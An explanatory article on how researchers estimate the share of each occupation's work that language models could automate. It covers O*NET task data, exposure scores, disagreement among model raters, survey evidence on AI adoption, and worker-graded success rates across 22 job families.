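# How the share of work that language models can automate varies by occupation and task length

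## Jobs as bundles of tasks, and what counts as automating one

Most economists who estimate how much paid work language models could do begin by breaking jobs into tasks. An accountant, for example, reconciles ledgers, answers auditors' questions and trains new staff, and a model may handle the ledgers well but the training hardly at all. So the share of an occupation that a model could automate depends on which tasks it involves. It also seems to depend on how long those tasks take people, since models tend to fail more often on longer ones.

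### How O*NET describes a job

For American jobs, the task lists usually come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database. The August 2026 release contains 18,838 task statements, each belonging to one occupation (O*NET, *Task Statements*). Workers in those jobs and occupational experts rate the tasks for importance, relevance and frequency, and 912 occupations have such data (O*NET, *What's New?*, 2026). Tasks with a relevance of at least 67% and a mean importance of at least 3.0 count as "core", and the rest are "supplemental".

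O*NET's *Task Ratings* show how often workers do a task but not how many hours it takes, which anyone adding up an occupation's tasks will want to know. A daily task may take four minutes or four hours.

O*NET's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* lists 14 tasks for paralegals, who held about 376,200 American jobs in 2024. Some tasks are entirely text work, such as preparing affidavits and legal correspondence, but others are not, such as meeting clients, calling witnesses to testify at hearings, and inventorying property for estate planning. Probably few paralegals do all 14. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, paralegals in small firms may follow a case from beginning to end, while those in larger firms may work on a single phase of it. Because an O*NET occupation is a composite, a figure for "paralegals" can be quite inaccurate for many of them.

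Job families group occupations with similar work, skills, education and credentials. O*NET's *Browse by Job Family* uses the 23 families of the Standard Occupational Classification, the US government's scheme for sorting jobs. Paralegals belong to the Legal family, whose eight entries in O*NET also include lawyers, judges and title examiners (who search property records). These families are broad, so an average for Legal may not describe either judges or title examiners.

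One of the 14 paralegal tasks, "Request, review, and summarize relevant records for the cases", is too general for anyone to attempt or grade. To test a model on it, researchers have to write a concrete example of the task, known as a task instance. For example, the model might get the hospital records of a client hurt in a car crash and have to write two pages for the lawyer on the injuries and treatment. Instances of the same task can differ a lot in difficulty, and an instance often covers only part of the task. In this example, someone still has to request the records from the hospital.

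### Exposure, success, use and job loss

Writing about AI and jobs often slides between four quantities, and the paralegal's case summary is a convenient way to pull them apart.

Exposure is a judgment that a language model could save time on a task, made without testing whether the model succeeds. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* uses one such set of ratings, in which a task is fully exposed if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast. A rater would very likely count summarizing records as fully exposed, without looking at a summary, because language models can condense text in seconds.

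Success is the share of outputs that meet a stated standard, and it can be low where exposure is high. A model can produce two fluent pages that leave out the client's earlier back injury, which the other side's lawyer will certainly bring up. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a survey from the research group MIT FutureTech, had experienced workers grade outputs from 41 models. In the Legal family 49.8% of the outputs were usable without edits, the lowest figure of the 22 families in the survey. Every task had already passed a screen for exposure, in which GPT-4 estimated a time saving of at least 10%. So the legal tasks were all exposed by that standard, and about half of the outputs fell short anyway. (The models came out between June 2023 and August 2025, and current ones very likely do better.)

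Even if the summaries are good, actual use can still be low. The firm may worry about sending medical records to an outside company, its case files may sit in software that the model cannot open, or a partner may insist that a person read every page. Anthropic gives legal constraints, software requirements and human checking as likely reasons why use falls short of what is feasible. In computer and mathematical occupations, the exposure ratings cover 94% of tasks, while Claude's recorded use covers 33%. Authorizing drug refills is rated as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not observed Claude doing it. However, Anthropic sees only its own traffic, so a clinic using a rival's model would not appear in its data.

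Tasks are also easier in tests than in an office. Mertens and colleagues put all the information the model needed into a test instance of roughly 150 words. A real injury file can run to hundreds of pages, and gathering it is part of the work.

The last quantity is jobs lost. Even if every law firm adopted the tool, the case summary would still be one task among 14, and firms could respond by hiring fewer paralegals or by taking on more cases. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI to make paralegals more efficient at research and document preparation, which it warns may reduce demand for them. It still projects almost no change in paralegal jobs, with 376,800 in 2034, 600 more than in 2024. In newer projections, it expects legal occupations as a whole to grow about as fast as the average through 2035.

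The Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections are weak reassurance. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the Bureau assumes technology will progress in line with historical experience and adjusts for new technology conservatively. If AI breaks with the historical pattern, the projections will mostly miss the change.

Exposure to AI does not by itself determine whether an occupation is projected to grow or shrink. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) place customer service representatives and web developers in the same top group. Yet according to the technology news site TechInformed, the Bureau projects that by 2035 employment will fall 5% for customer service representatives and grow nearly 4% for web developers. The categories do not separate work that AI takes over from work that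 it helps with, and the Bureau warns against reading them as forecasts.

Measured job losses from AI are harder to find than projected ones. Anthropic compared unemployment among the quarter of workers whose jobs saw the most AI use with unemployment among workers whose jobs saw none. It found no clear change in the gap since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it could have missed a smaller one. People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the high-use occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. Some who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in their old ones or gone back to school.

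The four quantities do not always shrink in this order. Use can be high where success is low, because people use drafts they know they will have to fix.

### Useful with edits, or usable as it stands

If a paralegal can correct a model's summary in twenty minutes instead of spending three hours writing one, that saves a lot of time, but the firm still needs the paralegal. Any success rate therefore depends on how the grader distinguishes helping a worker from replacing one.

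Mertens and colleagues asked workers to score each output from 1 to 9 as a hypothetical manager would see it. An output scored 1 to 3 needs substantial or complete rework. One scored 4 to 6 is useful after edits, which the researchers count as assistance. One scored 7 or higher is usable as delivered, which they count as potential automation. A 7 is minimally sufficient, an 8 matches the work of an average worker, and a 9 exceeds it.

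A small error can put an output on the wrong side of that line. In one instance, a restaurant's till has failed and a server must write three checks for a table of five, with a $12 plate of calamari at half price and split between two of the checks. Each half should cost $3. One model charged $6 for each, so with tax those two checks were each $3.24 too high. Anyone who noticed could fix the error in a minute, but a server who handed over the checks as delivered would have overcharged the table. Even an output that needs no edits may still need to be checked by someone who can tell that it is correct, and the success rate does not include that person's time.

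Studies of everyday use define automation differently. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) gives the definitions Anthropic applies to conversations with Claude. Automation means that the user hands over a complete task with minimal interaction, or that the model works through it guided by feedback from its environment. Augmentation means that the user and the model collaborate, for instance by refining a draft together, or that the user is checking work or learning something. These definitions depend on how the conversation went, regardless of the quality of the result. If a paralegal pastes in the records, takes the summary and rewrites half of it in a word processor, the usage data would probably count the conversation as automation. In the MIT survey, the same summary would score below 7. The two automation figures can therefore differ for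 the same occupation without either being wrong.

### Task length is human time

Researchers in this field measure a task's length by the time a competent person needs for it. They don't count the model's running time, which would be a poor guide because a model can draft a week's worth of planning in about a minute. In the examples from Mertens and colleagues, the restaurant checks take 5 minutes, a status presentation on a delayed software project takes 4 hours, and designing a nine-month leadership program for a manufacturer takes a week. The times are the workers' own estimates, with a median of 2.75 hours.

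The time a task takes a person is a rough measure of its difficulty. Longer tasks usually have more steps, and when later steps depend on earlier ones, a single mistake can spoil everything after it. But some long tasks are merely repetitive. Checking forty similar invoices takes far longer than checking one, but is no harder at any point. The recorded time can also be ambiguous. One instance asks a tutor to outline a 30-minute video session with a struggling student, and its recorded length is also 30 minutes, so it is unclear whether the worker was timing the outline or the session.

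Researchers put task length on a logarithmic scale because an extra hour matters much more to a one-hour task than to a fifty-hour one. Each equal step on the scale is a tenfold increase, such as from six minutes to one hour or from one hour to ten.

### Log-odds

To relate success rates to task length, researchers convert the rates into log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 60% success rate gives odds of 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, about 0.41 in this case. A 50% rate has log-odds of zero, and lower rates have negative log-odds. Success rates must stay between 0% and 100%, but log-odds have no limits, so a straight line fitted to them never predicts an impossible success rate such as 104%.

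The length slope is the change in the log-odds of success when task length grows tenfold. Across their whole survey Mertens and colleagues estimate it at −0.27. What that means in percentage points depends on the starting point:

| Success rate | Odds | Log-odds | Success rate after a fall of 0.27 in log-odds | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.0 | 2.20 | 87.3% | 2.7 |
| 75% | 3.0 | 1.10 | 69.6% | 5.4 |
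| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 | 53.4% | 6.6 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0 | 43.3% | 6.7 |
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 | 7.8% | 2.2 |

With this slope, a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks should succeed on about 53% of ten-hour tasks and 47% of hundred-hour tasks. A slope near zero would mean length hardly matters. Software researchers often summarize this kind of curve with a time horizon, the task length at which they predict a model will succeed half the time.

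### From one task to the economy

Using a graded case summary to support a claim about the economy requires several more estimates, each built on the last. Researchers first decide which of an occupation's tasks a language model could attempt at all, which for paralegals excludes calling witnesses. They then use tests to estimate the model's success rate on the remaining tasks. If the real tasks are longer than the tested ones, they can use the length slope to adjust that rate. Weighting the tasks by time or pay then gives the automatable share, the part of the occupation's work that a model could complete to a stated standard without human edits. Forecasters combine these shares across occupations to estimate effects on output or wages.

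The automatable share of an occupation is a product of estimates, so an error in the first one changes the result by the same proportion. Suppose paralegals spend half their hours on work that a model could attempt, and the model succeeds on half of that work, measured in hours. The automatable share is then 25%. If they actually spend 80% of their hours on such work, the share is 40%, even though the model's success rate is the same.

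## How much of each job family's work a language model could help with

Estimates of how much of an occupation's work a language model could attempt usually come from exposure scores, which average the exposure ratings of the occupation's tasks. Researchers can score the whole economy this way because they don't have to test a model. The scores depend on who rates the tasks, how much time a model must save for a task to count as exposed, and how well the task list describes the job.

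### From a task description to a score

Many recent scores adapt a scheme from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2024). A rater labels each task. E0 means a language model would not save enough time to matter. E1 means a chatbot alone would save enough. E2 means the saving depends on extra software built around the model, such as a program that retrieves a client's files from the firm's records. Some versions add E3 for tasks where the model also has to interpret images.

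The rater is now often a language model. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) prints the instructions for one. The model receives an occupation and its description, a single task, and the broader work activities the task belongs to. It must return a label from E0 to E3 with a paragraph of reasoning. A longer version of the prompt adds news reports and survey data about the job, along with instructions to split the task into subtasks and assess each one.

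To get from labels to a job, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, start from 44 general work activities in a national survey of British workers. The workers said how important each activity was in their own job, which gives weights from 1 (essential) to 0 (no part of the job). The raters were language models, and they gave a probability for each label instead of choosing one, because an activity as broad as problem solving has some parts that suit a model and others that don't. Direct exposure (E1) counts in full and the other two kinds count half:

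task score = P(E1) + 0.5 × [P(E2) + P(E3)]

job score = sum of (importance × task score) ÷ sum of importance

With invented numbers for a paralegal who has only three tasks, the calculation looks like this:

| Task | Importance | P(E0) | P(E1) | P(E2) + P(E3) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Summarizing records | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
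| Meeting clients | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The paralegal's job score is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.1) / 2.5 = 0.68. The weights measure importance, and a vital task may take only ten minutes a week, so the score does not mean that a model could help with 68% of the paralegal's hours, much less do 68% of the work.

The half weight is a convention that amounts to assuming about half of the feasible software will come into use in the near term. Eloundou and colleagues report three versions of their score: α leaves out tasks that need extra software, β counts them at half, and ζ counts them in full. For the invented paralegal, these scores would be 0.56, 0.68 and 0.80. Henseke and colleagues checked the weight against workers' reports of using AI. For most of their raters, the best-fitting weight was closer to a third, but changing it made almost no difference to how well the scores predicted use.

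### Half, a quarter or a tenth of the time

Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed only if AI could cut the time it takes by at least half. Henseke and colleagues require a cut of at least a quarter, and Mertens and colleagues require at least a tenth. To meet these thresholds, a worker would have to finish a one-hour task in no more than 30, 45 and 54 minutes, respectively, which would raise output per hour by at least 100%, 33% and 11%.

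The choice of threshold greatly affects the share of jobs counted as highly exposed. When Henseke and colleagues raised theirs from a quarter to a half without changing the rest of the prompt, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%. A statement such as "29% of jobs are highly exposed" therefore means little without the threshold. The order of the jobs barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two versions (1 would mean an identical order), so a comparison such as "accountants are more exposed than bricklayers" would probably hold at any threshold.

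Mertens and colleagues wanted a list of tasks worth testing, so a low threshold suited their purpose. They used GPT-4 to estimate the saving on 18,786 O*NET tasks and kept the 11,768 (62.6%) with an estimated saving of at least 10%. Many of these tasks are only partly text work. For example, inventorying the property in an estate could plausibly pass because a model can turn rough notes into a tidy list, although someone still has to search the house.

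In a second filter, GPT-5 wrote concrete instances of each task and checked that they covered a meaningful part of the task, needed only text as output, and contained all the necessary information. It could not produce enough valid instances for 232 tasks after repeated attempts, which left 11,536 tasks for the survey.

The 62.6% figure is the share of task descriptions that language models can help with, not the share of American work. A duty that three million people perform every day counts as much as one that a few hundred perform once a year. A 10% saving might also be too small for a worker to notice.

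### Desk families and physical families

The tasks Mertens and colleagues set out to exclude were mainly physical, so the screen removes more from some job families than from others. Managers, lawyers and programmers mostly produce words, numbers and code. Construction workers and healthcare aides do some paperwork, but most of their work is lifting, fitting, washing and moving.

The survey that followed leans heavily toward desk work. Of its 60,845 ratings, 6,510 are for management tasks and 5,755 for computer and mathematical tasks, compared with 1,060 for healthcare support and 665 for construction and extraction. These counts are a poor measure of each family's exposure, because they also depend on how many tasks O*NET lists for the family and which workers signed up. Legal has only 600 ratings, fewer than construction, because it is a small family, not because legal work involves less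 text.

The British scores compare occupations more directly. Henseke and colleagues scored workers from 0 to 100 by how exposed their jobs were relative to everyone else's. Senior managers, professionals and technicians averaged 69, while junior managers, associate professionals and clerical workers averaged 65. Workers in skilled trades, personal services and sales averaged 29, and those in machine operative, customer service and elementary jobs, such as warehouse work, averaged 14. Among 78 narrower occupations, research and development managers ranked first, information technology professionals second, and elementary construction occupations last.

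Most of this pattern comes from reading and writing. The model raters scored writing and reading long documents near the top of the 44 activities, along with keeping up to date and applying new knowledge. They scored physical strength and stamina lowest.

Physical occupations still contain some exposed work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) uses human raters' labels of O*NET tasks from Eloundou and colleagues, and finds at least one exposed task in 809 of 872 occupations (93%). Anthropic's usage records show AI carrying out at least one task in 555 of the 872 (64%). A single task is a very low standard, since a car electronics installer who could use a chatbot to write up an invoice would count toward the 93%.

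### The Bureau of Labor Statistics' categories

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a grouping of occupations by exposure to AI, based on five outside sources. According to TechInformed, three are theoretical, comparing AI's capabilities with an occupation's tasks or abilities, and two draw on people's conversations with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The Bureau converts the scores to percentile ranks and clusters occupations into four groups: low, moderate, high and very high. The very high group has 206 detailed occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives, whose projected employment moves in opposite directions.

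The groups are based on ranks, so "very high" means only that an occupation is more exposed than most others. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, the groups would stay about the same.

The inputs are also old. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that the theoretical sources describe AI as of mid-2023 or earlier, about three years before it published the categories, and that most of the five leave out images and video. All of them treat an occupation as separate parts with no bottlenecks between them. If a paralegal has to wait two weeks for a hospital to send the records needed for a case summary, writing the summary in seconds will hardly speed up the case, but the wait would not change the exposure score.

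Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that whoever sorts chats into tasks can usually see the text but not the user's occupation, so a lawyer revising a contract and a nurse revising a leaflet can both be filed under a generic heading. More than 15% of classified ChatGPT conversations fall under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. When Bick and colleagues compared the Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot data and their own survey, no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. They conclude that measures of occupational exposure built from chats are probably inaccurate. The Bureau's categories very likely contain some of that error, though the three theoretical sources should reduce it.

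### Nine raters for the same jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also warns that when a language model does the rating, the results depend on the model and the prompt. To measure how much, Henseke and colleagues gave nine models the same instructions, 44 activities and 25 occupational groups. The models were three versions of Google's Gemini, five of OpenAI's GPT models, and GLM 5.2, a Chinese model.

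The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the rater. The average job's score varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46. Many jobs apparently score just below 0.5 with the stricter raters, so a slightly more lenient rater moves many of them above it. A count of "highly exposed" jobs from a single model therefore mostly reflects how high that model's scores tend to be.

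The raters agreed much more on the order of jobs. Rank correlations between pairs of raters ran from 0.74 to 0.92, with a median of 0.81. All nine raters placed the two higher-skilled groups of workers at least 31 points above the two lower-skilled ones. They agreed less on exact positions. For example, media professionals came 3rd on average, but individual raters put them anywhere from 1st to 15th.

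Henseke and colleagues also looked for the source of the disagreement by changing one thing at a time. The reliability figures here run up to 1, which would mean that repeated ratings always put the activities in the same order:

| What changed between ratings | Reliability of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.96 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.89 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.85 |
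| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.84 |
| Company | 0.76 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.75 |

Rerunning the same model therefore makes the results look more reliable than they are, since most of the disagreement appears only when the model changes. Switching between versions of Gemini changed the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model.

Averaging all nine raters raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 to 0.96. But averaging can't remove mistakes that all the models share, and they may well share some, since they were presumably trained on many of the same articles about which jobs AI will change. If those articles exaggerate what AI can do for financial analysts, for example, all nine ratings could be wrong in the same way. Human raters are not obviously a better standard, since they read the news too. In the original work by Eloundou and colleagues, people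 and GPT-4 agreed on about 66% of work activities.

The MIT screen relied on GPT-4 alone. Another model could easily have kept a share noticeably different from 62.6%, because overall shares are the kind of figure that varies most between raters. This matters less for the survey than it would for an exposure index, because the survey still tests the borderline tasks that pass the screen.

### What the task lists leave out

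Even a perfect rater can't rate tasks that O*NET leaves out. For *TaskNet* (2026), a November working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Jennifer Wang and colleagues interviewed people about their daily work to find out how much O*NET misses. Nordqvist (2026) describes the procedure in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*. An automated system processed interviews with 132 workers in six occupations, which yielded 2,726 reports of tasks. The researchers condensed these into 202 task statements, and another 318 people in the same occupations rated the statements for relevance and importance.

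Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refined an existing entry. The interviews matched only 75% of the 118 tasks that O*NET lists for these occupations, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026). The unmatched tasks may be out of date, or they may be real duties that didn't come up, since there were only about 22 interviews per occupation.

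The 79 missing tasks leave a fairly small gap in O*NET's coverage. The researchers checked O*NET and their new list against reports from workers whose interviews they had not used to build the new list. O*NET covered 79% of the tasks those workers described, and the new list covered 89%. Nearly two-fifths of the new statements had no O*NET counterpart, yet coverage rose by only ten points, so many of the additions are probably uncommon duties or finer divisions of familiar ones. The new list matched 72.5% of the activities in employers' job postings, only slightly more than O*NET's 70.2%.

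Some of the gaps are recent. EconoTimes reports that AI created or reshaped five of the tasks, including prompt design in software engineering and the review of AI-generated legal material. An older task list would not include, for example, a paralegal checking a model's summaries.

When the researchers switched lists, exposure estimates rose in some cases and fell in others. This is mildly reassuring about averages across many occupations, where errors in both directions can partly cancel, but it is little help to someone who wants the figure for one occupation. The comparison covered six occupations, which is too few to show how large the errors usually are.

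Shorter lists of activities leave out much more. The 44 activities in the British survey account for only about a third of working hours, and for as little as 17% in some occupational groups. Henseke and colleagues assume that the missing hours resemble the hours the survey covers. To test this, they compared pairs of workers in which only one reported using AI. The AI user scored higher on their index 72% of the time. This fell to 66% when they treated all the missing time as unexposed, and to 52%, close to chance, when they treated it as fully exposed. The assumption therefore works better than either extreme, but it could still be wrong about particular jobs.

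### Exposure and actual use

If exposure scores identify work that AI can speed up, people in exposed occupations should be using it more. Bick and colleagues tested this with an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, which covered 13,920 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers gave their occupation and then saw the ten most important activities that O*NET associates with it, which are shorter and more general than O*NET's tasks. They ticked the activities that were part of their job, 4.7 on average, and then marked those for which they regularly used generative AI.

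Unlike chat records, this design includes people who don't use AI and covers every company's product. But it depends on workers knowing that they are using AI, so it probably misses some tools built into other software.

Bick and colleagues compared adoption with six exposure scores. Three are the versions from Eloundou and colleagues. Felten and colleagues (2021) matched the abilities an occupation requires with those AI systems have shown, Webb (2020) measured the overlap between job tasks and patents, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) rated how well work suits machine learning. The table gives the share of the variation in adoption that each score explains:

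| Exposure score | Across occupations | Across work activities |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou α (chatbot alone) | 5% | 7% |
| Eloundou β (extra software counts half) | 40% | 34% |
| Eloundou ζ (extra software counts fully) | 50% | 44% |
| Felten | 53% | – |
| Webb | 23% | – |
| Brynjolfsson | 1% | – |

The best scores explain about half of the differences between occupations, which is respectable for judgments that mostly predate the tools people now use. The gap between α and ζ is large. Ratings of what a bare chatbot could do in 2023 barely predict who uses AI today, perhaps because current products can search, open files and run code, so they already include much of the "extra software" that the raters had to imagine.

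For particular occupations, the predictions can be far off. These are among the largest misses when Bick and colleagues use ζ to predict adoption:

| Occupation | Predicted share using AI | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
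| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Clerical workers use AI much less than their exposure suggests. Bick and colleagues suspect this is because of privacy rules, standardized procedures, and employees who have little to gain by experimenting. Chief executives and teachers can more often decide for themselves how to work. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them.

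The construction figure is more doubtful. Occupations needed only 20 respondents to be included in this comparison, and with a sample that small, a measured rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 points. A list of the biggest misses also tends to include occupations where chance exaggerated the gap. Equipment operators who answer online surveys may also be unusually comfortable with computers. The rates for general maintenance workers (11%) and painters (10%) look closer to what the exposure scores would predict.

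AI use shows a similar divide between desk and physical work activities. About half of the workers who research laws and precedents use AI for it, well above the 28% predicted from exposure. Nobody in the survey reported using AI to collect specimens from patients, prepare treatment areas or assist with medical procedures, which are typical duties in healthcare support.

Bick and colleagues call current adoption "widespread but shallow". Their summary for the St. Louis Fed, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), reports that 45% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs by May 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. More than 80% of occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only 40% had rates above 50%, and 16% had rates above 70%. Among individual work activities, more than 40% had adoption rates above 20%, fewer than 3% had rates above 50%, and none reached 70%. Even for the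 most popular use, reading documents to gather technical information, 39% of the people who did it worked without AI.

People with the same job often differ in whether they use AI. A worker's detailed occupation explains less than 18% of the variation between individuals, and the best exposure scores explain about 9%. Within a job, AI use seems to depend more on the worker than on the activity, such as when a paralegal summarizes records. Bick and colleagues looked at whether workers in the same job used AI for each activity. The activity alone explained 11% of the variation, and the activity and the individual worker together explained 44%. Age, sex, education and race accounted for little of the difference between workers.

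Experience may be part of the reason. Users who had started at least six months earlier used AI for about 0.4 more activities than newer users in the same occupation. Keen people also start sooner, so enthusiasm probably explains some of that difference. But Bick and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use AI for a given activity if their other activities were popular uses of AI, which is harder to explain by enthusiasm alone. If people carry the habit from one activity to the next, use will keep growing within occupations even if the models stop improving.

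## Success rates by job family when experienced workers judge the output

The MIT survey by Mertens and colleagues is the broadest attempt to measure whether a model's output is good enough to use, which exposure scores and usage records don't show. Its July 2026 version has 60,845 ratings of 12,078 instances of 6,648 O*NET tasks, a little over half of the eligible ones.

### How the survey worked

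GPT-5 wrote six instances of each task that passed the 10% screen. It was instructed to describe situations that an experienced worker could realistically face, avoid exam-style framing, and choose problems that a good answer could deal with in three pages or less. The prompt for checking how much of the original duty an instance covers includes an example of poor coverage, in which writing a procedure for helping clients eat covers at most 10% of a home health aide's duty to help clients bathe, eat and dress.

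Five models from a pool of 41 then answered each instance. The pool ranged from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to models small enough to run on a laptop, such as Gemma 3 1B. All five got the same prompt, which included the occupation, the task, the scenario and an instruction to write no more than 700 words.

The word limit reduced the graders' reading, but it may have worsened the models' results on tasks that call for a long document. Mertens and colleagues doubt that it mattered much, since 84% of the answers were under 600 words. This is weak evidence, because a model that shortens its answer to stay within the limit will often finish well below it.

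The graders came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. They had to live in the United States and report at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each worker picked a task from a list for their job and said whether a specific instance of it was realistic and representative. If it wasn't, a new instance replaced it. The worker then scored the five answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. Only one worker graded each set of answers, so the survey can't measure how often two workers would agree about the same answer.

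Mertens and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected. They turned away 13.7% of would-be participants for lack of experience and excluded 11.6% for failing more than one of four attention checks. They also excluded people who gave nearly identical scores to everything, rushed through the pages or contradicted themselves.

Some careless grading probably remains, since about 41% of the final ratings come from people who failed exactly one attention check. But their fitted curve differs from that of people who failed none by less than a percentage point on typical tasks, so this group doesn't seem to distort the results. Job experience is mostly self-reported. The researchers verified some participants' work histories in a subset of occupations, and those people's answers did not differ meaningfully from the rest.

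### What the workers accepted

Workers scored 60% of the outputs at 7 or higher (usable without edits), 49.7% at 8 or higher (at least average-worker quality) and 27% at 9. Only about 10% got exactly 7, so workers rated most of the usable outputs above the minimum. If every worker had scored one point lower, the success rate would have fallen to 49.7%.

Most of the rejected outputs were still useful after edits. These scored 4 to 6 and made up about 30% of all outputs. The rest, at most about a tenth of all outputs, scored 1 to 3.

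The scores reflect more than factual accuracy. In one instance, the task is a hotel manager's weekend roster that uses at most 760 hours of labor, with two housekeepers out sick and a wedding on Saturday night. The worker found one answer confusing and said it missed steps. Its shifts add up to about 400 hours, well within the limit, but the answer only includes a statement that it complies, without the total. A better answer lists each shift and gives the correct total of 514 hours, so a manager could check and use that roster much more easily.

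An acceptable answer can also leave work undone. In another instance, a network administrator has to design a training session on a new login system, including a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. In one answer, the quiz section contains only a heading and an invitation to take the quiz. The answer that Mertens and colleagues present as the good one has a sensible, timed plan for the session, but it doesn't contain the guide or the quiz either. It only says to send people links to them, so someone still has to write both.

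The 60% figure averages over strong and weak models. The fitted curves imply that models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) succeed on about 67% of one-hour tasks, compared with 59% for smaller ones. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the success rate of the best available models rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

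The survey includes none of today's leading models, so current success rates are very likely higher. The ranking of job families may have changed less, because newer models in the survey beat older ones by similar amounts in most families.

### Success in the 22 job families

The table shows, for each job family, the share of outputs usable without edits and the share of O*NET tasks that passed the 10% screen. The last column comes from the first version of the paper (Mertens et al., March 2026), which used 17,205 ratings.

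| Job family | Success rate | Ratings | Tasks passing the screen | First version (ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, Maintenance, and Repair | 69.0% | 920 | 29% | 72.5% (120) |
| Construction and Extraction | 68.4% | 665 | 18% | 71.0% (210) |
| Healthcare Support | 68.0% | 1,060 | 42% | 63.8% (475) |
| Farming, Fishing, and Forestry | 68.0% | 175 | 33% | 62.5% (40) |
| Production | 67.9% | 1,425 | 26% | 68.6% (185) |
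| Building and Grounds Cleaning and Maintenance | 66.8% | 355 | 35% | 65.0% (140) |
| Transportation and Material Moving | 66.0% | 1,110 | 42% | 70.6% (245) |
| Personal Care and Service | 65.5% | 1,770 | 50% | 68.9% (485) |
| Protective Service | 64.9% | 925 | 53% | 61.4% (210) |
| Healthcare Practitioners and Technical | 64.9% | 5,235 | 62% | 65.9% (1,395) |
| Food Preparation and Serving Related | 64.8% | 1,275 | 37% | 65.5% (835) |
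| Office and Administrative Support | 63.9% | 5,680 | 81% | 63.2% (1,865) |
| Sales and Related | 62.6% | 2,965 | 77% | 62.6% (855) |
| Community and Social Service | 61.5% | 2,015 | 83% | 62.2% (720) |
| Educational Instruction and Library | 61.0% | 6,050 | 81% | 60.4% (1,615) |
| Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media | 57.4% | 3,955 | 71% | 55.2% (1,035) |
| Management | 56.0% | 6,510 | 91% | 52.7% (1,920) |
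| Computer and Mathematical | 55.6% | 5,755 | 94% | 55.9% (1,955) |
| Business and Financial Operations | 55.6% | 5,925 | 93% | 56.7% (1,475) |
| Architecture and Engineering | 55.1% | 2,725 | 84% | 52.8% (580) |
| Life, Physical, and Social Science | 54.8% | 3,750 | 85% | 51.8% (595) |
| Legal | 49.8% | 600 | 85% | 46.8% (250) |

Seven job families have success rates between 50% and 57%, and they are mostly professional desk work: law, science, engineering, finance, computing, management and the arts. The other fifteen have rates between 61% and 69%. This seems to be the opposite of what exposure scores would suggest, since they rank software developers near the top and construction workers at the bottom.

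The screen probably explains much of this pattern. Models did better in job families where fewer tasks passed the screen, with a rank correlation of about −0.92 across the 22 families between the share of tasks that passed and the models' success on them. GPT-4 kept 94% of computing tasks, so the survey covers nearly everything that programmers and data scientists do, including the hard parts. It kept only 18% of construction tasks, and these are presumably paperwork such as materials lists, daily reports and safety briefings, which is rarely the hard part of the job.

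A higher success rate in construction therefore doesn't mean that models can do more of the job. Multiplying the success rate by the share of tasks kept gives about 12% for construction and 52% for computing. These figures are very crude because they count every task equally, regardless of how long people spend on it.

The way GPT-5 wrote the instances probably also widened the gap. Its instructions were to match each instance's difficulty to the usual education and training for the job, and to use plain language and avoid unnecessary scientific detail for manual and vocational jobs. Each instance is therefore meant to be hard for someone in that job, which could well make a roofer's instance easier for a model than an engineer's.

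The graders also differ by job family. People with construction experience graded the construction outputs, people with computing experience graded the computing outputs, and nobody graded both. An 8 means the output is as good as an average worker's, so the standard changes from job to job. The average lawyer writes a lot of memos and may well be harder to match in writing than the average electrician. Lawyers may also judge a memo more harshly than electricians judge a maintenance log. The survey can't separate the quality of the output from the strictness of the graders.

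Task length explains little of the 13-point gap in success rates between construction and computing. The average task took 12 hours in construction and 20 in computing, and across the whole survey, a difference of that size corresponds to only one or two points.

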